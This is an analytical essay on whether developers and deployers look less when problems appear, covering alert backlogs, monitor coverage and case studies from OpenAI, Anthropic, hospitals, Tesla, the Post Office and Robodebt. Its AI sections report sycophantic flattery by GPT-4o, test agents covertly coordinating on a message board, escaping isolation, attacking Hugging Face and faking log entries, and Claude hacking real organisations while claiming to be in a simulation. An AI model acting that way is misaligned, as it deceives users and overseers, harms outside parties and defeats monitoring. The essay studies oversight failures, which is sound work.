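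The backlog lasts much longer than the bad days. Each bad day adds 1,500 unread alerts, so a week with five of them leaves 7,500. The team can read only 100 extra alerts on a quiet day, so it needs 75 quiet days to catch up. By then the fault may have harmed many more people, and the team must be strongly tempted to close old alerts in bulk.

An outsider could tell overload from avoidance by counting the alerts a team reviews. An overloaded team reviews as many as it can. If its limit is 500 a day, the number reviewed rises to 500 and stays there as more alerts arrive, while the share reviewed falls. If the team reviews only 200 on a day with 2,000, capacity isn't the whole explanation. Serious alerts may take longer to investigate than ordinary ones, so hours worked would be a better measure than alerts closed.

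Automated reviewers can handle far more alerts than people can. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or restrain those models through prompts, according to CyberScoop. But automated review mostly shifts the bottleneck to whoever must decide what to do about the alerts flagged as serious. Ranking the alerts helps more. If 200 of 2,000 alerts were real incidents and the ranking were perfect, a team that could read only 500 alerts would still find all 200 incidents.

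However, a company chooses the size of its review team, and a company that keeps it small knows that the team will fall behind when something goes wrong. It may only be saving money, but a small team also lets a company that would rather not know about problems miss them without anyone having to decide to ignore them.

### Telling the causes apart

Reviews may fall as suspicion rises either because people find bad news distressing or because the company saves money by not knowing, so a falling review rate doesn't show which motive is at work. A company that looks away to save money would start looking if it had to pay for the harm, or if finding a fault cost it less. Someone who looks away to avoid distress would still do so even if the company paid for all of the harm and nobody else could ever see the result.

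A remedy that doesn't fit the cause can fail or make things worse. Heavier fines don't help an overloaded team, at least until the company hires more people. A duty to disclose whatever the company finds won't make a complacent team start looking, and it gives a calculating company another reason not to look. Several causes can also act together. For example, a complacent company might cut its review team during a quiet year, leaving a smaller team that is then overwhelmed.

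| Cause | What it predicts | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Distress: bad news is painful to the people who decide whether to look | Review falls after mild warning signs, even if the findings would stay private, and may recover after a severe failure | Give the review to people who have no stake in the product |
| Strategy: a known fault costs the company more than an unknown one | Review falls as suspicion grows if the company bears little of the harm, and rises if it bears most of it | Make the company bear more of the harm, require it to test, and reduce penalties for faults that it finds and reports |
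| Capacity: there are more alerts than people can review | The share reviewed falls in bad weeks, but the number reviewed stays at the team's limit | Rank alerts by seriousness, review a random sample of the rest, and keep extra reviewers on call |
| Complacency: a long run of good results makes checking seem unnecessary | Review falls during quiet periods, before any warning signs, and recovers after bad news | Set a minimum review rate for quiet periods, and plant known faults to see whether reviewers catch them |

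## Have AI developers looked less when their results looked bad?

The limited public record doesn't show that AI developers have looked less when their results looked bad. In the three best-documented cases, developers gave too little weight to early signs of trouble or never looked for any, then searched hard once a failure was public. None of these cases clearly shows a company monitoring less because it expected bad news.

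### What outsiders can see

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measure of openness among AI developers. It scored 13 companies that build large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

The two averages come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show that developers disclosed less as the risks grew. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged, and the researchers deliberately made several of the others stricter. The group of companies also changed, with Chinese developers joining the index for the first time. Only 7 companies prepared their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. The researchers scored the other 6 from public sources, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher.

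Six companies that appeared in both years lost points: Amazon 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Comparing the same companies removes the effect of the newcomers but not of the new questions. Disclosures that companies stopped making are firmer evidence. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. None of that information concerns monitoring, though.

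Seven of the questions concern monitoring after release, and the companies satisfied 43% of them on average. OpenAI satisfied 71% and Anthropic 57%, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero. The questions cover, for example, whether a company rewards outsiders who report flaws and whether it discloses major security incidents. None covers what share of conversations or alerts the company examines, so the scores don't measure how much each company reviews.

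The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) focuses more on incidents. The Partnership, a non-profit, used more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to assess 13 organisations. It judged that since 2025 the leading companies had made moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest limited progress. The public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

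The Partnership also found that developers put more effort into collecting feedback about security risks than about wider safety concerns. This finding covers where companies look, as well as what they publish. Theft of a model hurts its developer, while bad medical advice hurts the user. The emphasis on security therefore fits the idea that companies look hardest for the harms they suffer themselves, but it doesn't show that they look less when trouble is likely.

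Published policies don't answer this question either, because they describe what a company intends to do and stay the same when a busy team starts skipping reviews. Sidhu and colleagues read the safety frameworks of eleven developers. Six developers stated clearly that they monitor their models' outputs. The other five, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, were vague. OpenAI mentioned a plan for monitoring and responding to incidents but gave no operational details.

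To find out whether scrutiny changed as the news got worse, one has to reconstruct individual cases, mostly from what the companies wrote afterwards.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

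Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, as the company later disclosed. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy as the problem, though staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and so did the A/B tests, which compare users given the new version with users who keep the old one. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back because of the testers' impressions alone, and it chose to release it.

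The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the numbers over its testers. The numbers were also worse evidence than they seemed, because people tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them, so a test of whether users like a model will favour a sycophantic one. The A/B tests couldn't have revealed the sycophancy, which may well have improved the results.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI cancelled a test or read fewer transcripts once its testers had doubts about the update. But it didn't increase its scrutiny either, though the doubts gave it some reason to, and it released the update without first measuring what had bothered the testers.

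Anyone with an account could see the fault, so it was confirmed and publicized at almost the same time. Late on the Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI was already changing the model's system prompt, and it soon withdrew the update. Scrutiny clearly rose, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a longer account that followed, OpenAI explained what it had missed and promised better tests.

The ostrich effect, in which people avoid information they expect to be bad, fits this case poorly because most of the evidence OpenAI had was good. Complacency fits better, since reassuring results made a further check seem unnecessary, but a single release isn't enough to show that checking had declined.

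### What OpenAI saw before the Hugging Face attack

The activity that led to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began two months earlier. OpenAI was training and testing agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, and intended most of them to work in isolation. On 12 May, one agent left a note for the others on a shared internal service. By 26 May, some had reached the internet. These dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which the company published on 26 August with its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

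OpenAI worked out much of this only afterwards. The table lists what its staff noticed at the time.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the shared notes as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the alert of 5 July were still unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A security monitor reported unusual scanning of the research network, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
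| 5 July | After the shared service collapsed, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator access to it | They took the service offline and closed the gaps they had found. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
| 19 July | A security monitor reported unusual activity involving internal accounts | They began stopping the tests and investigated |
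| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turned up among files that the agents had stored elsewhere | They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed the link, and OpenAI went public the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents a week after it ended and more than three weeks after the alert of 27 June. According to California's complaint, OpenAI learned what had happened only from Hugging Face. But according to the technical report, OpenAI's own alert started the investigation, and Hugging Face then confirmed the connection.

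The alert of 27 June is the most revealing. The logs existed, a monitor raised an alert, and the people who reviewed it worked out that the agents were using the service as a message board. Monitoring then failed at escalation. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered. They seem to have treated the work of cooperating agents as an ordinary security hole and fixed it.

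OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post published the same day says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The people who looked at the evidence may have let the test continue because they had seen too much cheating to find it alarming. OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a long-standing problem that mostly involves simple shortcuts, such as finding the answers on a public website. A responder who has seen agents do this many times could easily dismiss a message board as just another trick. Managers who judge a bad result by a more lenient standard make a similar mistake. This explanation is a guess, because OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signals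 when it published its account. The staff may instead have thought that stopping the test was not worthwhile.

### The monitors that weren't running

OpenAI had other monitors that might have caught the agents sooner. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and an automated reviewer can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. Before the attack, OpenAI used such reviewers on many of its most advanced training runs and on most of its internal use of coding agents, but not on these cybersecurity tests. OpenAI estimates that the system it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little optimistic, because by then OpenAI had used the lessons of the attack to improve its monitors.

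Coverage was therefore poor where the danger was great. In these tests, OpenAI removed safeguards from powerful models and asked them to break into software. It had a good reason to remove them, since a filter that blocks hacking would hide how well a model can hack. But that reason doesn't justify leaving out a monitor that only observes and blocks nothing. The technical report gives a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had historically concentrated this kind of monitoring on coding agents, not on research.

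The gap in monitoring existed before the bad news arrived, so a wish to avoid that news can't explain how it began. The events of July are more awkward for OpenAI. After 5 July, its staff knew that an intruder had taken control of an internal service, and they had revoked the agents' credentials. Two days later the tests resumed, still without the monitors that OpenAI used elsewhere.

This kind of scrutiny stayed the same when it should have increased. If the leaders had been avoiding bad news, they would have reduced it. Most likely, they thought they had fixed the problem. This may be better described as misjudgement than complacency, which usually takes longer than two days to develop.

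Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July gave OpenAI another reason to look. OpenAI asked whether it was a victim of the break-in, but apparently didn't consider that it might be responsible until its own alert on 19 July led to evidence that it was.

After that, scrutiny rose steeply. OpenAI shut down the tests, brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and other outside advisers, and searched millions of records of earlier training and tests. Some of the pressure came from outside, with AI executives demanding more details by 24 July (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete.

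The search found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the attack. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had also risen sharply. Both trends were in the training run's records, but OpenAI measured them only after the attack.

### Who could check OpenAI's account?

Nearly everything known about who at OpenAI noticed what, and when, comes from OpenAI. But the company let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days at its offices. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. They found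 that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

But OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own network. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, all about the models, the agents' behaviour and the test. The scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well it had investigated and what it planned to change.

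OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100. The investigators couldn't question the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI said that model was unavailable to its own researchers too.

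OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. But the agreed questions did not cover how OpenAI's staff had responded to the warnings. METR's report explains in great detail why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but it wasn't designed to explain why the on-call staff let the test continue.

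METR also acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it knew its report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions.

METR found clear signs that agents had faked entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The fakes METR found were small trials, but it couldn't rule out having missed more sophisticated ones. Anyone reconstructing an incident from stored records has to consider that the AI system may have altered them.

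### Anthropic goes looking

OpenAI's bad news led at least one competitor to look harder for problems of its own. OpenAI disclosed the news on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It examined 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April.

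Anthropic could have found the problems sooner, since it had kept the transcripts and the search took about two days. The company admits that it and the outside firm that built the tests could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. But nothing suggests that Anthropic was avoiding a review, because it believed the tests had no internet connection. This isn't clearly complacency either, since there is no sign that anyone had checked more carefully before.

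Anthropic's response after 21 July is better evidence. The news from OpenAI suggested that other developers might have the same problem, but it added no alerts to Anthropic's queue, so overload can't have distorted the response. Anthropic looked much harder, which is the opposite of the ostrich effect and what a company would do if it reacted to bad news with alarm.

Anthropic's decision to look is also some evidence against strategic ignorance. The two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins, so the incidents might never have come out. A company that cared only about its own interests would have had good reason not to look. Anthropic published what it found within a week.

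Less flattering explanations are possible, and they matter for predicting what other companies would do. After OpenAI's disclosure, journalists and regulators were likely to ask every developer the same question, so not knowing the answer became riskier. A company also has less to lose by being open if what it finds is milder than its rival's incident. Anthropic's announcement lists several ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's, and most of them favor Anthropic. Both motives are strongest just after a competitor's failure and would give a company little reason to look for problems at other times. Meta later made a similar admission, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

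Anthropic's first search was hurried, and the AI agent the company used to find the relevant transcripts missed some of them, including those of a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic noticed this in August, while it was gathering transcripts for METR, an outside investigator, to examine.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. A first filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

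This is less reassuring if the search misses many incidents. If it catches each incident with probability *d*, it catches all four with probability *d*⁴, which is about 5% when *d* is 0.47. Finding all four is therefore just about compatible with a search that misses half of all incidents. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. In a separate test, a new monitor that reads Claude's reasoning missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because that reasoning led it to treat the targets as not real.

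In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. After further analysis, Anthropic concluded that Claude had disregarded considerable evidence to the contrary, and that the company shouldn't have taken Claude's word for what Claude believed. The first interpretation was more comfortable for Anthropic. The company blames the mistake on its haste to disclose, which is plausible, and it corrected itself in public.

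Anthropic has given METR more access than OpenAI did. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

### Tests are not customers

OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents in 2026 all happened during tests, so they are only indirect evidence about the monitoring of deployed systems. Developers usually protect their released products better. OpenAI's products have automated reviewers and other safeguards that it left out of these tests. It later found that ChatGPT's standard set-up could make its models over a hundred times less likely to attack computer infrastructure. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. Developers may therefore miss less in ordinary use than they did in these tests.

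In other ways, tests are easier to monitor than deployed systems. A developer can read every transcript of a test without invading anyone's privacy, and it knows what it asked the model to do. When a hospital uses the model to talk with patients, the developer can't read the conversations as freely, and the hospital may hold the records.

Customers also complain, which gives a company more warnings to follow up or ignore. The ostrich effect therefore has more opportunities to occur with a product than with a test. Customers encountered the fault in only one of the three cases, GPT-4o, but OpenAI made its most important decision in that case before the release.

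The failure to escalate is the part most likely to apply to deployed products too. If a warning about a test doesn't reach the right person at OpenAI, a warning about a product might not either, unless the company handles the two differently.

### Unwelcome research

A company can also avoid bad news by stopping a study before it produces results. Finishing the study and then withholding the results is concealment. Outsiders would have trouble detecting either unless an employee spoke up or a court obtained the documents.

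OpenAI hasn't admitted to doing either with GPT-4o. The company was already researching related problems, such as models that mirror their users and users who become emotionally dependent on a model, but that research had not yet become part of the release process. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to the process. The episode looks like poor coordination between researchers and the people who approve releases. There is no evidence that managers ignored the research because they disliked its findings.

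To tell neglect from avoidance, we would need to know when each study ended and what it had found by then. Suppose a developer begins 40 studies of possible harm, and 20 of them produce bad early results. If 12 of those 20 end early, compared with 4 of the other 20, the difference would be a reason to suspect avoidance. There could still be an innocent explanation, because a study that finds a serious fault in its first month may not need to continue.

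The available surveys contain nothing so detailed. Wan and colleagues found that only 4 of the 13 companies both evaluated their models' risks before release and published the results at release. They suggest that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits, which would be a reason to withhold results but not necessarily to stop the research. Companies that declined to take part in the index gave other reasons. One said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy.

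Both OpenAI and Anthropic published unflattering research after their incidents became public. Anthropic reported, for example, that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulated version of one incident, and that two newer models were willing to about 30% of the time. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these figures, but publication after an incident is public is little evidence of how a company treats such research when only the company suspects a fault.

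### The cases nobody hears about

These cases are a poor sample because they include only problems that became public. Suppose AI developers receive 100 warning signs, investigate 50 and choose not to investigate the other 50. If 60% of the problems they investigate eventually become public but only 10% of those they avoid do, outsiders will hear of 30 investigations and 5 cases of avoidance. Avoidance would then account for one in seven known cases, even though developers avoided half of the warning signs.

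The bias can also run the other way, because quick repairs seldom become public, while a warning that a company ignores may become a scandal. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, so we can't infer much about how common avoidance is from three cases that don't clearly show it.

The known cases also come from two of the more open companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which both scored above average on the transparency index's monitoring questions. A company that scored zero and has announced no incidents may never have looked for any.

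Hindsight also distorts the individual cases. After a disaster, investigators find the alert that mattered but rarely count the similar alerts that turned out to be harmless. If OpenAI's on-call staff had correctly dismissed 200 similar alerts that spring, their advice on 27 June was reasonable, though it turned out to be wrong; it is much harder to excuse if there had been only three. OpenAI's account of the alert doesn't give the number.

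## Have organisations that use automated systems looked less when problems appeared?

At least two public bodies looked less after problems appeared. The UK Post Office dismissed the outside investigators of its Horizon accounting system after they found serious problems, and Australian officials never obtained a final version of a review of their "Robodebt" scheme. The evidence against American hospitals and Tesla is weaker. Many hospitals check only some of their models, and Tesla blames its late crash reports on faulty data collection.

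### What deployers can and can't see

A hospital that uses a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, soon learns which of its patients had sepsis. The developer learns this only if the hospital shares its records. But the hospital usually can't inspect the model's workings, and it can't easily tell whether the model is failing elsewhere.

Organisations that use AI often depend on one supplier for both the model and the data needed to check it. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 74% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2025 had models from the company that supplied their electronic patient records.

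The supplier and the user of a system can also each assume that the other is checking it. When researchers criticised a sepsis model made by Epic, a large American supplier of patient-record software, the company replied that each health system has to set its own alert thresholds, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A hospital that trusted that the model was accurate might never have checked whether its own threshold was right.

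Liability can make a deployer more or less willing to look for faults. A hospital that finds a fault in a model it bought can blame the supplier and demand a repair, so the discovery may cost it less than it would cost the developer. But the hospital may also have to revisit every decision it made with the model's help. If reopening a decision costs £500, a fault discovered after 100 decisions costs £50,000, and one discovered after 100,000 costs £50 million. A deployer that didn't check early therefore has more reason to avoid checking as decisions accumulate.

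### Which hospitals check their models

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 national survey in which hospitals reported what share of their predictive models they had evaluated on their own data. Checking for bias means testing, for example, whether a model gives more false alarms for some groups of patients than for others.

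| Type of check | At least a few models | All or most models | Respondent didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after installation | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The last column is the most worrying. Nearly one in five respondents couldn't say whether anyone had checked the models after installation, even though each was supposed to be the person who knew most about their hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. Very few seem to have answered that nobody had checked.

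Independent hospitals checked their models least. After installation, 38% monitored all or most of them, compared with 62% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems. The shares that evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy were 41% and 76%. Rural and government-owned hospitals also checked less, as did "critical access" hospitals, which are small and far from other hospitals. For-profit hospitals reported the most checking, with 83% evaluating all or most of their models for accuracy.

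A shortage of staff and money could explain most of this. A small rural hospital may have nobody who can run such a test, and nothing in the survey suggests that these hospitals had more reason than others to expect bad results.

Hospitals also seem more likely to check models where mistakes are most dangerous. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that, in the 2023 survey, hospitals using models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to check them locally than those using models for outpatient follow-up or billing. But billing was the fastest-growing use. Chang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals using predictive AI for billing rose from 36% to 61% in a year.

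These figures can't show whether hospitals check their models less after finding problems. A hospital that tested a model once, got a bad result and cancelled the next test would give the same answer as one that tests every month. Also, only about half of the hospitals responded. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for hospitals' size and type, but they couldn't correct for any reluctance to discuss neglected models.

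### The sepsis alerts of 2020

Epic's sepsis model calculates a risk score from a patient's records and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts in four health systems before and after the first COVID-19 case. From three weeks before that case to three weeks after it, alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634.

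The University of Michigan, one of the four systems, switched off the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had complained of too many alerts.

The hospital silenced its alerts just as they multiplied. This resembles avoidance, but the alerts were information about patients, not about how well the model worked. The nurses' complaints were about the model, and the hospital acted on them quickly. It also seems to have kept recording the scores, because Wong and colleagues could analyse them up to 25 April.

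The alerts weren't very informative either. A patient flagged by the model had a 12% chance of having sepsis, so staff had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The 12% figure comes from Michigan's own records for 2018 and 2019. In those records, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), according to NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung institute. The researchers published the 12% figure in 2021, so whoever paused the alerts may not have known it.

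Pausing the alerts risked missing some sepsis cases. In response to the same research, Epic pointed out that its model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed, about 7% of the sepsis cases. That might justify the extra work in an ordinary month, but nurses had far less time to spare in April 2020. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, observed in University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts.

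Triage is therefore the better explanation, but it isn't certain. Wong and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the alerts were during the pandemic. Many of the remaining patients were sicker than usual, so a larger share of the alerts may have been justified.

Scrutiny of the Epic sepsis model rose after signs of problems appeared, which also counts against avoidance. Researchers from Michigan and two other universities went on to test the model on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, from January 2020 to June 2022, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

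Michigan's conduct before the pandemic is harder to defend. Its doctors had believed the model was better than it was, and researchers proved them wrong using the hospital's own records. The researchers defined sepsis by standard diagnostic criteria, whereas Epic's definition relied on the treatment patients received. A hospital that accepted Epic's definition could have checked the model and still been reassured.

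### Tesla's late crash reports

Tesla develops its driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and collects data from the cars that use them. Unlike a hospital, it can therefore inspect the inside of the system, but it still has to find out what happened on the road.

Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which such a system was running shortly before impact. Tesla had to report most of these crashes within one or five days of learning about them. On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry because many reports had arrived several months or more after the crash. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 of these late reports. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it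 had fixed.

Later correspondence somewhat supports this explanation. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter of 10 October, Tesla realised that some of its data sources weren't identifying crashes as intended, then went back through the older data. If so, some of the reports were late because Tesla had started looking harder. Many of the reports arrived in a single batch, as one would expect if the company was clearing a backlog.

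The date Tesla first knew of each crash matters a great deal. A driver using Full Self-Driving was in a fatal crash on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it 212 days later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began work on an update to the software that detects when glare or dust is impairing the cameras, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

If Tesla learned of the crash only that June, its recording had failed for seven months, but it then reacted within a day. In that case it might not have broken the rule, because the deadline runs from the day the company learns of a crash. If Tesla had known since the winter, it had kept a fatal crash from the regulator and perhaps postponed a repair. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the date it received notice of each crash on the list.

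Tesla's difficulties extended beyond one batch. It told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. In its first letter, dated 25 September, NHTSA also asked about crashes that customers had described in complaints and claims but that Tesla might never have reported. In its October letter, it asked why Tesla hadn't reported a crash that killed four people and that the press had covered.

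Crashes can also go unrecorded without anyone choosing to look less. In a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, both critics of Tesla, point out that the company's automatic system receives nothing from a car if the crash wrecks its communications equipment. Recording therefore fails most often in the worst crashes. A company that knows about this gap can fill it by following up complaints, lawsuits and news reports, and the gap is harder to excuse if it doesn't.

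*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had redacted the crash description in 99.9% of its nearly 4,000 reports as confidential business information. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. Tesla's redactions hide from the public what the company has already told the regulator, and their rate has been the same every year, so we can't tell from them whether Tesla looks less when it expects bad news.

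Tesla had until 21 November 2025 to answer NHTSA's questions about the late reports, and the regulator doesn't appear to have published a finding. In March 2026, it upgraded its separate investigation of crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) shows that it was still waiting for some of Tesla's answers that August. From what is public so far, faulty data collection is at least as plausible an explanation for the late reports as avoidance.

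### The Post Office and its investigators

Outsiders have to guess at the motives of hospitals and Tesla. In two older cases, Horizon and Robodebt, courts and public inquiries obtained the internal papers. Neither involved AI in the modern sense. Horizon kept the accounts of Post Office branches, and Robodebt's central step was a simple division. But in both cases, officials relied on a computer's output to accuse people of owing money, and had to decide how closely to examine that output when those people objected.

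ICL, a computer company that became part of Fujitsu, built Horizon, which the Post Office began installing in 1999. The Post Office expected the subpostmasters who ran its branches to make good any shortfalls that Horizon showed. Over the next 16 years, Post Office prosecutions that relied on Horizon led to about 700 convictions.

In May 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* reported on seven subpostmasters who blamed the software. In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior Post Office manager, wrote an internal paper defending it. He wrote that the Post Office had considered an independent review and decided against one, partly because it believed no review would satisfy the critics. He also warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any review in court, and would have to stop its prosecutions if it appeared to doubt its own system.

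This is the clearest example of strategic ignorance among these cases. Outsiders raised a suspicion with the Post Office, and one of its managers, Ismay, wrote down what it stood to lose by investigating. He may well have believed that Horizon was sound. But the prosecutions already under way made it risky to investigate, just as past decisions make a late check risky for any deployer.

The Post Office was also concealing problems by then. In autumn 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had caused errors in the accounts of about 60 branches, and warned in their notes that news of it could affect court cases. That October, a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, without hearing about the bug.

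Scrutiny rose in 2012, after Members of Parliament took up the subpostmasters' complaints. The Post Office appointed Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, to investigate. In its interim report of July 2013, Second Sight said it had so far found no system-wide fault in the software, but it described defects that had affected 76 branches and criticised how the Post Office supported and investigated its subpostmasters.

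A week later Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence for its prosecutions had known of bugs and failed to tell the courts. In August he wrote again because he had heard that someone had ordered minutes of meetings about Horizon's faults to be shredded. The Post Office had expert legal advice from that summer that some of its convictions might be unsafe, but the people it had convicted didn't learn of Clarke's advice until 2020.

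Second Sight continued its work under a mediation scheme, to which about 150 subpostmasters applied. In February 2015 Ian Henderson, one of its two directors, told a parliamentary committee that the Post Office was withholding prosecution files the firm needed. On 10 March the Post Office closed the scheme's supervising group and gave Second Sight notice, saying it had finished investigating the cases itself. In its last general report, that April, Second Sight concluded that the Post Office had often failed to look for the cause of a shortfall before prosecuting.

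The Post Office ended the investigation after nearly three years, while the investigators were asking for files that would have tested its prosecutions. It could reasonably have wanted to stop paying for the work, but the timing makes that hard to accept as the whole reason. In 2016, after the subpostmasters had begun to sue, the Post Office's chairman, Tim Parker, acting on legal advice, also halted follow-up work from a further review.

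The Post Office scrutinised Horizon less after signs of problems appeared, and its scrutiny fell most when outsiders came close to examining the prosecutions. By 2015 it was difficult to tell whether the Post Office was avoiding information or concealing it. It knew that Horizon had bugs and that a key witness was unreliable, but it didn't know how many convictions were wrong, and it dismissed the people who were trying to find out. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

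### The advice that Robodebt's officials didn't want

Australia's Department of Human Services used Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to look for people who had received too much in benefits. The system divided a person's yearly income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The system averages her A$13,000 over the whole year, which gives A$500 a fortnight. It therefore records A$500 of undeclared income for each fortnight on benefits, and she has to prove that she didn't earn it. The government eventually accepted that such averages couldn't establish a debt. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

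In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging income in this way didn't fit the law. The 2015 proposal to ministers nevertheless said no change in the law was needed. Neither department asked the Solicitor-General, who gives the government its most authoritative legal opinions, to settle the matter.

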